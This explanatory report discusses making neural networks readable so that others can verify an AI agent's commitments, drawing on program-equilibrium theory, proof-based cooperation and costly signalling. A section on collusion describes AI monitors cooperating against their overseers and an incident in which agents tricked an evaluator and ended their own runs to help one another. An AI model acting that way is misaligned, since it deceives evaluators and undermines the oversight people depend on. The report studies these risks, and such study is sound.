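# Training neural networks to be inspectable so that others can read their commitments

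## What it takes to read a commitment from a neural network

A neural network is readable when an outsider can work out from its weights, the numbers set by training, what it will do in a given range of situations. Readability matters for cooperation because agreements often fail when each side would keep its word if it could count on the other, but neither can tell whether the other is reliable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, a call for research proposals, lists uncertainty about what other agents will do among the main causes of failed cooperation and asks whether access to an AI agent's code could reduce it. Because an AI agent is software, its developer can share all of its weights. The proposal is that developers could also train the agent so that outsiders can understand those weights and check what it will do before dealing with it.

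The committer is the agent, or the agent's developer, that wants others to believe the agent will act in a stated way. The reader is whoever inspects the committer's network to check whether the agent will do so, which could be another agent, a person, or a third party such as an auditor.

### Commitment, credibility and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The idea of commitment comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) described it as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing a $16,000 limit would not convince the seller, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying even one dollar over the limit would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller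 can only accept the offer or refuse it.

The bet works only if the seller can see and understand it. Commitment is a fact about what the committer will do, and credibility is the other side's well-founded belief in that fact. Schelling also noted that the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Any loophole that the other side can see weakens the commitment.

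Schelling separated threats from promises, and held that an agreement needs a promise wherever it leaves an incentive to cheat. The standard model of such an agreement is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for discovering the game, which they had two colleagues play a hundred times in 1950. The familiar story came from Albert Tucker. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, confessing as defecting. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives the game with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0:

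| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell shows the row player's payoff first. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. In the one-shot version they meet only once, and neither can punish the other later or damage its reputation.

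Schelling's essay includes a game of the same structure, and he observed that one player's ability to bind itself is enough if the other can move first. With these payoffs, suppose the reader moves first and the committer has promised to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A reader who believes the promise expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. An unconditional promise to cooperate would fail, because the reader could then defect and collect 5. A reader who thinks the promise will hold with probability *q* expects 3*q* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and should cooperate when *q* exceeds one third. Without evidence, the reader has reason to put *q* near zero, since a committer that has already received cooperation earns 5 by breaking its word and 3 by keeping it. The threshold rises if betrayal is worse for the reader. If the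 reader lost 10 points when betrayed, instead of receiving 0, *q* would have to exceed 11/13, or about 85 percent.

When both players move at the same time, each must make a commitment that binds only if the other is also bound. The theory of program equilibrium covers this case, with players submitting programs that can read each other.

### Why the weights alone do not settle the matter

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does, and here the policy is a neural network. A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neurons' outputs, called activations, feed the layers above. Today's language models use a design called the transformer. *Locate,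 Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a stack of layers, each with a block of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block of neurons. Both blocks add their results to a running vector called the residual stream, which later layers use.

Developers design a training process that adjusts a neural network's weights, but nobody writes down the resulting policy. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces.

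A reader who holds the weights can at least run the network. One commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 post about how advanced AI systems might bind themselves, suggested that two agents could exchange their code and simulate each other in invented scenarios, including some that offer a chance of betrayal. Such tests cover only the scenarios somebody thought to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 pieces, so a reader can try only a tiny fraction of them, and a network can behave well on every prompt tried but badly when the commitment matters.

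Predicting how a network will behave in untried cases takes knowledge of its mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use this knowledge to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. A reader of commitments needs less understanding, because the prediction has to hold only in the situations the commitment covers.

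Even that is hard in a dense network, the ordinary kind in which nearly every weight is nonzero, because the parts of the computation do not match the parts of the architecture. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations span several layers. The network may also use a method that no person would look for. Researchers who studied a small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) found that it used Fourier transforms, where a human would add and carry, and they understood the strategy only in retrospect.

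A further obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts, or features, than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress a list of feature values *x* into a shorter vector *h = Wx*, and to recover the list as ReLU(*WᵀWx + b*), where each column of the weight matrix *W* is the direction that represents one feature and *b* is a list of constants. When the features were usually active, a network with five features and two dimensions kept the two most important features, gave each its own direction and dropped the other three. When the researchers made the features sparse, so that each was zero on most inputs, the network began to store extra features along overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, in which reading one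 feature picks up traces of the others.

A network can store two features in one dimension as *h = x₁ − x₂* and recover them as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(*−h*). If *x₁* is 0.8 and *x₂* is zero, both values come back exactly. If *x₂* is 0.5 instead, *h* falls to 0.3, so the first feature comes back as 0.3 and the second as zero. Sparse features are seldom active together, so these errors are rare, but a reader may care most about the cases where they occur. If one feature stood for "the partner has cooperated" and the other for "the partner cannot retaliate", a promise would really be tested when both held, and a reader who had worked out the network's conduct for each feature separately would get that case wrong.

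*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory of how well anyone can undo this packing. In theoretical models, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost as fast as the square of the number active at once. Sparse optimization, a more elaborate procedure, can work with a width roughly proportional to that number. These results assume the features are already known, but in a trained network the reader usually has to discover them too.

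How far superposition explains large networks remains open. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalize from their toy models, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, treats superposition as a theory that is useful in practice but little tested. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can also have mixed meanings without superposition, when a network keeps its features cleanly separate but in directions that do not line up with the neurons. Whatever the cause, reading a network neuron by neuron reveals very little. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes an early attempt in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of them, under 2 percent. A stronger model might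 now do better, but it would have to improve on that result by a wide margin.

### Explaining a network afterwards, or building it to be read

Post-hoc interpretation tries to explain an ordinary network that was trained only for performance. Its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each direction matches one feature. A reader needs the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that really produces the output. Researchers can measure part of this faithfulness by feeding the rewritten activations back into the network and seeing how much performance drops. Sharkey and colleagues report that when one team did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries, the result performed like a model trained with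 a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The dictionary evidently missed much of what GPT-4 relies on, and a reader checking a commitment cannot assume that the missing part is irrelevant to it.

A plausible description is also weak evidence. Shi and colleagues warn that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well, and they cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour, but interference makes such effects hard to predict, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) described the general difficulty as telling accurate explanations from stories that people impose on the network, and judged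 that the research had so far dissected only toy models or small fragments of larger ones.

The alternative is a network that is interpretable by design, meaning that its developers build or train it to be readable from the start. They might force most weights to zero, divide the network into modules, route its decisions through named concepts or write the rules directly into the weights. When this works well, a reader can trace a circuit, the subset of units and connections that carries out one behaviour, as experimenters have done in small sparse models. Making a network readable in this way lowers its performance or requires extra computation.

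People disagree about how much performance a network must lose to be interpretable. The 2020 post describes computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that many different models can usually do a given prediction task about equally well, and that some of them are likely to be understandable. Its author doubts that this carries over to general intelligence in a competitive setting where efficiency matters. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that many attempts to train for interpretable activations had fallen short on performance and had still let superposition return. Even so, they thought it might be a mistake to train only for performance and interpret later if the goal is a network that is both capable and understandable.

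### What the reader must establish

A reader who wants to rely on a network's promise needs to establish four things. This checklist is original to this report and applies however the developers made the network readable.

1. Which part of the network decides. An agent that also writes code and answers letters uses its weights for many purposes, and the reader has to find the ones that produce the choice to cooperate or defect.
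2. What that part computes, in every situation the commitment covers.
3. That nothing else in the agent overrides it. Coverage is the share of the agent's relevant behaviour that the readable part governs, with nothing else able to override it.
4. That the network on show is the one that will run, and that nobody will replace it before the promise falls due.

Coverage corresponds to Schelling's loopholes. The 2020 post raises the concern that even if a reader could inspect a modular agent's parts one at a time, a complex agent could still find opportunities to defect by using trustworthy-looking modules in underhanded ways. The post expresses doubt that an effective agent's reasoning in one area could ever be separate enough from its other abilities to rule this out.

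Replacing the network corresponds to the third party who releases the buyer from his bet. Reading the weights cannot rule this out, because they contain no information about which file the committer will load tomorrow, so the assurance has to come from outside the network. Another commenter on the post argued that in some situations verifying a network's behaviour would be enough if the agent commits in advance to using that network, for instance through a blockchain. Even then, according to the post, an agent could have undone the promise before the inspection by changing something in its surroundings.

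The commitment fails if any item on the list fails. A reader who is 90 percent sure of each of the four items, and whose doubts are independent, should be about 66 percent sure that the commitment holds (0.9 to the fourth power). That is more than enough to justify cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, but well short of the 85 percent needed if betrayal gives the reader −10 instead of 0.

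### Commitment ability, and whether interpretable means verifiable

The 2020 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, uses a broader notion than Schelling's. It defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to bring others to a model of its relevant future behaviour that matches the agent's own model of itself, or its genuine intentions. An agent whose plans others can see accurately therefore has commitment ability even if it has given up no options. The author concedes that the definition admits some bad cases, such as an agent that conveys its intentions correctly but doesn't mention relevant facts, or a process that it started earlier and that now runs without it.

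The post names three properties that a way of committing should have, and finds that none of its candidates obviously has all three. First, the method should be generally programmable, meaning that it suits a wide range of commitments and contracts. Lending an expensive camera to a sibling feels safe because the two will keep meeting, but that assurance depends on the relationship and can't be transferred to a deal with a stranger. Second, the method should depend little on particular architectures or, failing that, fit the kinds of AI that people are likely to build. Third, it should be economically viable, with costs that compare well with what the agents stand to gain or lose by bargaining. Networks that are interpretable by design most obviously have difficulty with the last two, since developers must depart from ordinary training and often accept weaker performance.

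Even with an efficient, general method for interpreting networks, the author doubts that being able to interpret an agent's decisions implies being able to simulate or otherwise verify them in a specific bargaining situation. An interpretation may explain how a network usually handles a class of problems, but the reader needs to know what it will do in this deal, with this partner and at these stakes. The author considers verification especially implausible when one agent is much more capable than the other, and possibly when the two are adversaries. On this view, readability depends partly on the reader, since a strong agent may be able to read a network that a weak one cannot. Several agents could jointly build a far more capable arbitrator to check commitments on their behalf, but the author worries that running it could cost more than the deals are worth.

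The commenter who suggested the blockchain was more hopeful, and thought it at least somewhat likely that one very large network could verify another's commitment with post-hoc methods alone, because scrutinizing such a system may be easier than hiding intentions inside it. The post treats the relative effort of concealing intentions very carefully and of detecting the concealment as a fundamental question, and leaves it unanswered.

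## What readable agents can achieve in theory

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how players who move at the same time can make the mutually conditional commitments they need. Each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses this definition with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0). A program can be a neural network, with its weights as the code. The theory describes a best case, in which each program receives all of the other's code and that code is certain to run.

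### A program that trusts only its copy

Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two players who submit it get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even though the players meet only once. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because nobody can do better than defect against a program that always defects.

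Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, restated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). Programs can support any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against opponents trying to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that amount is 1, so the result also covers unequal outcomes. If one player always cooperates and its partner cooperates half the time, the first averages 1.5 and the partner 4, and a suitable pair of programs can make this stable.

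Cooper and colleagues call these equilibria extremely fragile. Two slightly different versions of the program defect against each other, even though they follow the same rule. The problem is worse for neural networks, since two networks trained separately will practically never have identical weights, and a little further training would break any match. Checking for a copy also takes no understanding of the other network, so it can't help a reader who meets an unfamiliar one.

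### A program that cooperates on proof

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that reason about each other's code. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches all texts up to a fixed length *k* for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit DUPOC as long as DUPOC's proof system proves only true statements, because it then cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

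The limit on proof length matters even for simple opponents. A proof that an always-defecting program will defect does not fit into 10 characters, but Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be plenty.

When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, the reasoning seems to be circular. Each program will cooperate only if it first proves that the other will, and the other is looking for the same proof. Critch and colleagues put the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, and around 95 percent guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. In fact they cooperate once *k* is large enough. The proof uses a length-limited version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about statements that concern their own provability. It runs roughly as follows:

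1. Logicians can construct a sentence, Ψ, which states that if the agents verify Ψ, they will cooperate.
2. Suppose the agents verify Ψ. They can then also verify that they have done so, and the two facts together give them a proof that they will cooperate.
3. Their code makes them cooperate when they find such a proof. So if they verify Ψ they will cooperate, which is what Ψ states, and Ψ is therefore true.
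4. This argument is itself a proof of Ψ, and it is short enough for the agents to find. They verify Ψ, and so they cooperate.

Two DUPOCs also form a program equilibrium. A player who switches to another program can never defect while DUPOC cooperates, so it can't get the payoff of 5 and gets at most 3. Unlike the copy checker, DUPOC cooperates with many programs whose code differs from its own, provided it can verify their cooperation within its length limit. It defects against programs that are too tangled to analyse, even ones that would have cooperated. An agent that deals with DUPOCs therefore benefits from being readable as well as cooperative.

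The result does not require deterministic agents. Critch and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. When two such programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90 percent when *q* is 0.95.

CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect, sounds more generous but does worse. By the same circular argument, two CUPODs each find a proof of defection, and both defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) confirms many of these results with proof-checking software, and also proves that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions which cooperate only because they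 don't understand each other could start defecting once they become transparent, and that they should consider adopting DUPOC-like policies first. The same risk and advice apply to a developer who is about to make an agent readable.

### Running the other program instead of understanding it

Proofs are poorly suited to today's AI agents. Cooper and colleagues say that proving anything about another program's output may be "difficult or impossible" if that program is a large neural network. They favour simulation, in which one program runs the other to find its output.

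Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, since each simulated program would start a simulation of its own. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and cooperates only if the simulated program does. When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the process ends with probability 1. If ε is 5 percent, it takes 19 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, so the program that simulated it cooperates too, and so on up to the real move. A program that always defects gets a payoff of 5 in the 5 percent of cases where its opponent cooperates unconditionally and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2, compared with 3 when both cooperate.

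A program that simulates the others responds to how they act, regardless of how they are written. With more than two players, however, the simulations can multiply without end. If each program has to simulate two others, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average when ε is 5 percent. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs a shared list of random numbers, which lets them coordinate when to stop. They showed that simulation can then support essentially all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's general result, and proved that it cannot support all of them without the shared list.

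Readability could help a reader predict what an agent will do with inputs that nobody has run. Simulating a network requires its weights but no understanding of them, and program games are unusually easy to simulate because each program's only inputs are the other's code and some random numbers. An agent in use also responds to messages, records and tools that the reader may not foresee. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that simulation relies on the agent being unable to tell a simulation from reality, and expect this to become harder to guarantee as situations grow more complicated and agents more capable. Readability could also reduce the work of checking an agent, which is valuable in itself.

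### What cheaper reading buys

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer analysed a game in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. If Alice can't check what the AI will do, the company's best choice is to have it defect, so she doesn't hand over her money and neither gains anything.

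Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to inspect the AI and learn what it will do. An arrangement where she always inspects and the company always cooperates is not stable, because Alice would save her money and trust the AI blindly, and the company could then cheat. In the equilibrium with inspection, the company sends a defecting AI 7 percent of the time. Alice inspects five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without looking. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

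The 7 percent comes from the cost of inspection. Inspecting saves Alice $100,000 whenever the AI would have defected, so if that happens 7 percent of the time, inspecting is worth $7,000 to her, which is what it costs. If a more readable network cut the cost to $1,000, the company would defect only 1 percent of the time. Alice would inspect just as often, because her rate depends on how tempted the company is to defect. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough inspection makes possible an outcome that is better for both players.

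This breaks down if the agent can make random choices that the reader can't predict. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, studied a similar game in which cooperation earns each side $20,000, defection costs Alice $100,000 and inspection costs $2,000. By inspecting, Alice now learns only how likely the AI is to cooperate. Once she has paid, she will go ahead if she expects any gain, which requires a cooperation rate of just over 83.3 percent. The company therefore has no reason to offer more than about 83.5 percent. At that rate Alice expects to gain only about $200, far less than the inspection cost, so she stops inspecting and stays away, as she did at the start.

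Understanding the network better wouldn't help Alice here, since she already knows the exact probabilities. Having the option to trust the AI with a smaller stake does help, provided the AI doesn't know which option she chose. In the variant that Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues examined, the company must then keep its AI cooperating about 88 percent of the time to earn her full trust, and both sides gain if inspection is cheap. Another solution would be to rule out random choices in the situations the commitment covers, for example by running the network on a system that always takes its most probable action.

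### How much the reader must learn

Complete access to another agent's code is rare, so Duclaux and colleagues modeled partial transparency. Each program receives a belief about the other, which is a list of programs the other player might have submitted, with a probability for each. A fixed rule determines which belief each submitted program produces. If every program produces the same belief, the programs learn nothing about each other and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If the belief always identifies the right program with certainty, the result is Tennenholtz's setting.

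Duclaux and colleagues proved that partial information about a player's program is useless if cheating leaves no trace in it. If each player can always replace its program with one that produces the same belief in the other players but makes whatever move the player wants, and players don't randomize over programs, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. They give testing as an example, since an agent can behave differently on any input outside the tests. Tests deter cheating only if the agent can't tell them apart from the real situation. Reading a network's weights can improve on testing only if what the reader learns also holds for the untested inputs.

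To find out how much transparency cooperation needs, they ran experiments with eight simple programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The payoffs were 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Each program cooperated if the probability it assigned to facing an opponent it would cooperate with was at least a certain threshold, its level of caution. The researchers measured transparency from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium in a version where programs that behaved alike were easily mistaken for one another.

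| Caution | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency needed** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but full cooperation was stable at 0.48. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population ended up cooperating fully at or above the required transparency, and none did below it. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout. When the easily confused programs were those with similar code, the required transparency at a caution of 0.5 fell to 0.07, but programs that demanded certainty still needed full transparency.

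These figures don't transfer to neural networks. The eight programs were the only ones allowed and both players knew them all, whereas a network could have any of an enormous number of hidden behaviours. Some outcomes also depend on the answer to an unsolved problem in logic. Under the alternative assumption, cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but without a single clear threshold. DUPOC also loses its protection from exploitation in these experiments, because the belief it receives may be misleading. Still, the experiments make it plausible that partial knowledge is enough for a reader that doesn't require certainty.

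Agents can also cooperate without knowing which program the other player submitted. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that see only a single number, which measures how differently the two policies make the decision at hand. In the paper's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, its agent defects 20 percent of the time, but the gap also makes the other agent defect 10 percent of the time, and the first player's average payoff falls from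 3 to 2.9.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a single number measuring how different the players' policies are can support the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency, even if it can only be 0 or 1, provided the measure suits the outcome. In the proof, the number is 0 when both players have submitted exactly the intended policies, and 1 otherwise. The agents need to learn very little, but someone still has to check that the policies are the intended ones. They suggest that a mediator could supply the number, or that agents might see that their policies came from the same code base. An auditor who could read both networks might also supply the number and publish only the result, without disclosing the weights.

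According to Oesterheld and colleagues, a single number measuring how much the agents differ has two further advantages over full transparency. Under full transparency, at least one network must take as input another network with at least as many parameters as its own, which current machine learning handles badly. Full transparency also allows many equilibria, including lopsided bargains, but if the measure of difference meets a few natural conditions, the best equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is unique and has both players cooperating equally often.

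### How reliable the reading must be

The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose two agents each cooperate only if the other reads as a cooperator, and that a reader catches a defector with probability *q*. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. If cooperators are never misread, two of them earn 3 each. A defector earns 1 when caught and 5 when not, for an average of 5 − 4*q*. Defecting therefore earns no more than cooperating when *q* is at least 0.5.

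Suppose each agent misreads a cooperator 10 percent of the time, independently of the other. Two cooperators both cooperate 81 percent of the time, exactly one wrongly defects 18 percent of the time, and both defect 1 percent of the time. Each averages 0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89. A defector still earns 5 − 4*q*, so the threshold rises only slightly, to about 0.53.

The temptation to cheat affects the threshold much more than these false alarms do. With no false alarms, the threshold is the gain from cheating successfully (5 − 3) divided by the loss from being caught instead of getting away with it (5 − 1). If successful cheating paid 50 instead of 5, the threshold would be 47/49, or about 96 percent. The victim's loss does not affect the threshold, but it does affect whether the reader should risk cooperating at all.

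The relevant *q* is the chance of catching the defector that hides best. A method that catches nine out of ten ordinary defectors offers no protection if a developer can build a defector it always misses.

### Collusion, threats and stolen secrets

The Prisoner's Dilemma includes only the two players, but their cooperation can harm other people. Two sellers whose pricing agents read each other could keep prices high in the same way that two DUPOCs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that check on each other for developers, for example when one monitors another's work. If each agent would gain by reporting the other but both prefer that neither does, staying silent is the cooperative move. Cooperation in their experiments therefore represents collusion against the overseers, and they suggest that developers should control how much such agents can learn about one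 another.

They cite an incident in which OpenAI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. That incident motivates their work, but their evidence that transparency encourages collusion comes from the eight simple programs.

Readability can also make threats credible. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which a reader chooses up or down and a readable player chooses left or right. The reader's payoff comes first:

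| | Readable player: left | Readable player: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader: up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Reader: down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the reader cannot see the readable player's choice in advance, the readable player always does better by choosing left, so the reader chooses down and gets 2. If the reader can see it, there is a second equilibrium, in which the readable player commits to right and the reader's best reply is up. The reader then gets 1 and the readable player gets 2, so the reader is worse off for being able to read, even though reading is free and voluntary. Something similar happens in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If the reader is paid to read, and so always does, the equilibrium in which the readable driver swerves disappears, because that driver can now commit to going straight.

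Reading can hurt both sides if it exposes something private. In another of their examples, two people could start a business that earns each of them 100. One of them would keep the profit in an account with a four-letter password, which the other could try to guess. A wrong guess means jail, so the partner doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If the partner could easily simulate the account holder's choice of password, the partner would steal the money. The account holder would expect this and refuse to start the business, leaving both worse off.

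Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues found that in some situations where privacy matters, it is better for a reader to learn only the probabilities of an agent's choices than the choices themselves. A reader could then see that the agent picks its password at random without learning the password. The unpredictability that undermined Alice's trust is useful here, so developers who want a readable agent also have to decide which parts of its behaviour should stay hidden.

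## Whether choosing to be readable is a credible signal

In program equilibrium theory, the programs are readable from the start, but the developer of a neural network has to decide whether to make it readable. Others may draw conclusions from that decision as well as from the network. Readability could persuade them in three ways. It could be evidence, if the reader examines the network and finds a policy that keeps its promises. It could be a sunk cost, if the developer gives up capability that a developer planning to cheat would not give up. It could also tie the developer's hands, if others who have read the network would notice and punish a later defection.

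### Signals that work by being costly

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of costly signals in 1973, with education as his example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is. Suppose a better job is worth 10 to any applicant, and earning a degree takes effort equivalent to 6 for an able applicant and 12 for a less able one. Only able applicants will earn the degree, so employers can rely on it as a sign of ability even if it teaches nothing useful. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which only one type of sender sends the signal, so the signal identifies that type.

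The political scientist James Fearon adapted the idea to relations between states in 1997. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) builds on his two kinds of signal. A sender sinks costs by giving something up at the start without changing the relative value of its later options. A sender ties its hands by making it worse for itself to back down later, but it loses nothing if the occasion never arises. Schelling's house buyer tied his hands when he made his bet.

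Quek noticed that two questions separate these signals: whether the sender pays now or later, and whether the payment depends on what the sender goes on to do. That gives four combinations, and he named the two missing ones installment costs and reducible costs. For a readable network, they could look like this:

| | Owed whatever the agent does | Depends on what the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: extra computation for training a readable network | Reducible cost: a deposit that the developer recovers if the agent keeps its promise |
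| **Paid later** | Installment cost: weaker performance for as long as the network runs | Tied hands: lost business if the agent breaks its promise |

A developer gives up some capability for readability, and this is mainly an installment cost because the network performs worse every day it runs. Quek points out that a sender may stop paying installments, and the signal then needs support from another mechanism, such as tied hands. A developer could stop by quietly going back to a dense network.

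*Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four mechanisms to AI. It classes public commitments to test models as tied hands, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. The second label fits if the developer recovers the investment by keeping its promises, for example because partners bring more business to an agent they can check. If the developer would earn the same money while cheating, the investment is a sunk cost.

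Quek also tested how people judge such signals, in four online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each saw one mechanism at one cost, then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

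| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat no more credible than no cost, unless the sender could recover the cost by following through. Comparing the rows is risky because scores for threats with no cost ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on the wording. The participants were also judging threats, and their impressions don't establish what a careful reader of a promise should believe.

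### A price for becoming readable

The following model, which is original to this report, uses the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and two types of agent. When a partner cooperates, a cooperator keeps its word and a defector cheats. Partners defect against any agent they can't read, so an unreadable agent earns 1. Becoming readable lowers every agent's payoff by *k* points. A partner always recognizes a readable cooperator and catches a readable defector with probability *q*.

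The partner has also made a readable commitment to cooperate with any agent it reads as a cooperator and to defect against all others. Without that commitment, a partner could read an agent as a cooperator and then take advantage of it.

Becoming readable reduces an agent's payoff by *k*. A cooperator earns 3 − *k* if it becomes readable and 1 if it doesn't, so it becomes readable when *k* is at most 2. A defector that becomes readable earns 5 − *k* if it escapes detection and 1 − *k* if its partner catches it, which happens with probability *q*. Its average payoff is 5 − 4*q* − *k*, so it prefers to stay unreadable when *k* exceeds 4(1 − *q*). Becoming readable therefore identifies cooperators only if *k* is above 4(1 − *q*) and at most 2.

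| Chance of catching a defector (*q*) | Prices that separate the two types |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | Above 1.6, up to 2 |
| 0.75 | Above 1, up to 2 |
| 0.9 | Above 0.4, up to 2 |

If the partner learns nothing from the network, so that *q* is 0, no price can separate the types. Being trusted is worth 4 points to a defector and only 2 to a cooperator, so deterring defectors would take a price above 4, which cooperators would refuse to pay. At a price of 1, *q* must exceed 0.75 to deter defectors. Misreading cooperators makes separation harder. If the partner wrongly rejected 10 percent of them, and those agents then defected too, the highest price cooperators would pay would fall from 2 to 1.8, and *q* would have to exceed 0.55 for any price to work.

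The payoff lost by becoming readable still helps deter defectors when the reading is good but imperfect. Without that loss, even a defector with a 99 percent chance of detection would choose to be readable, since it would average 1.04 instead of 1. A loss of 0.05 would be enough to deter it.

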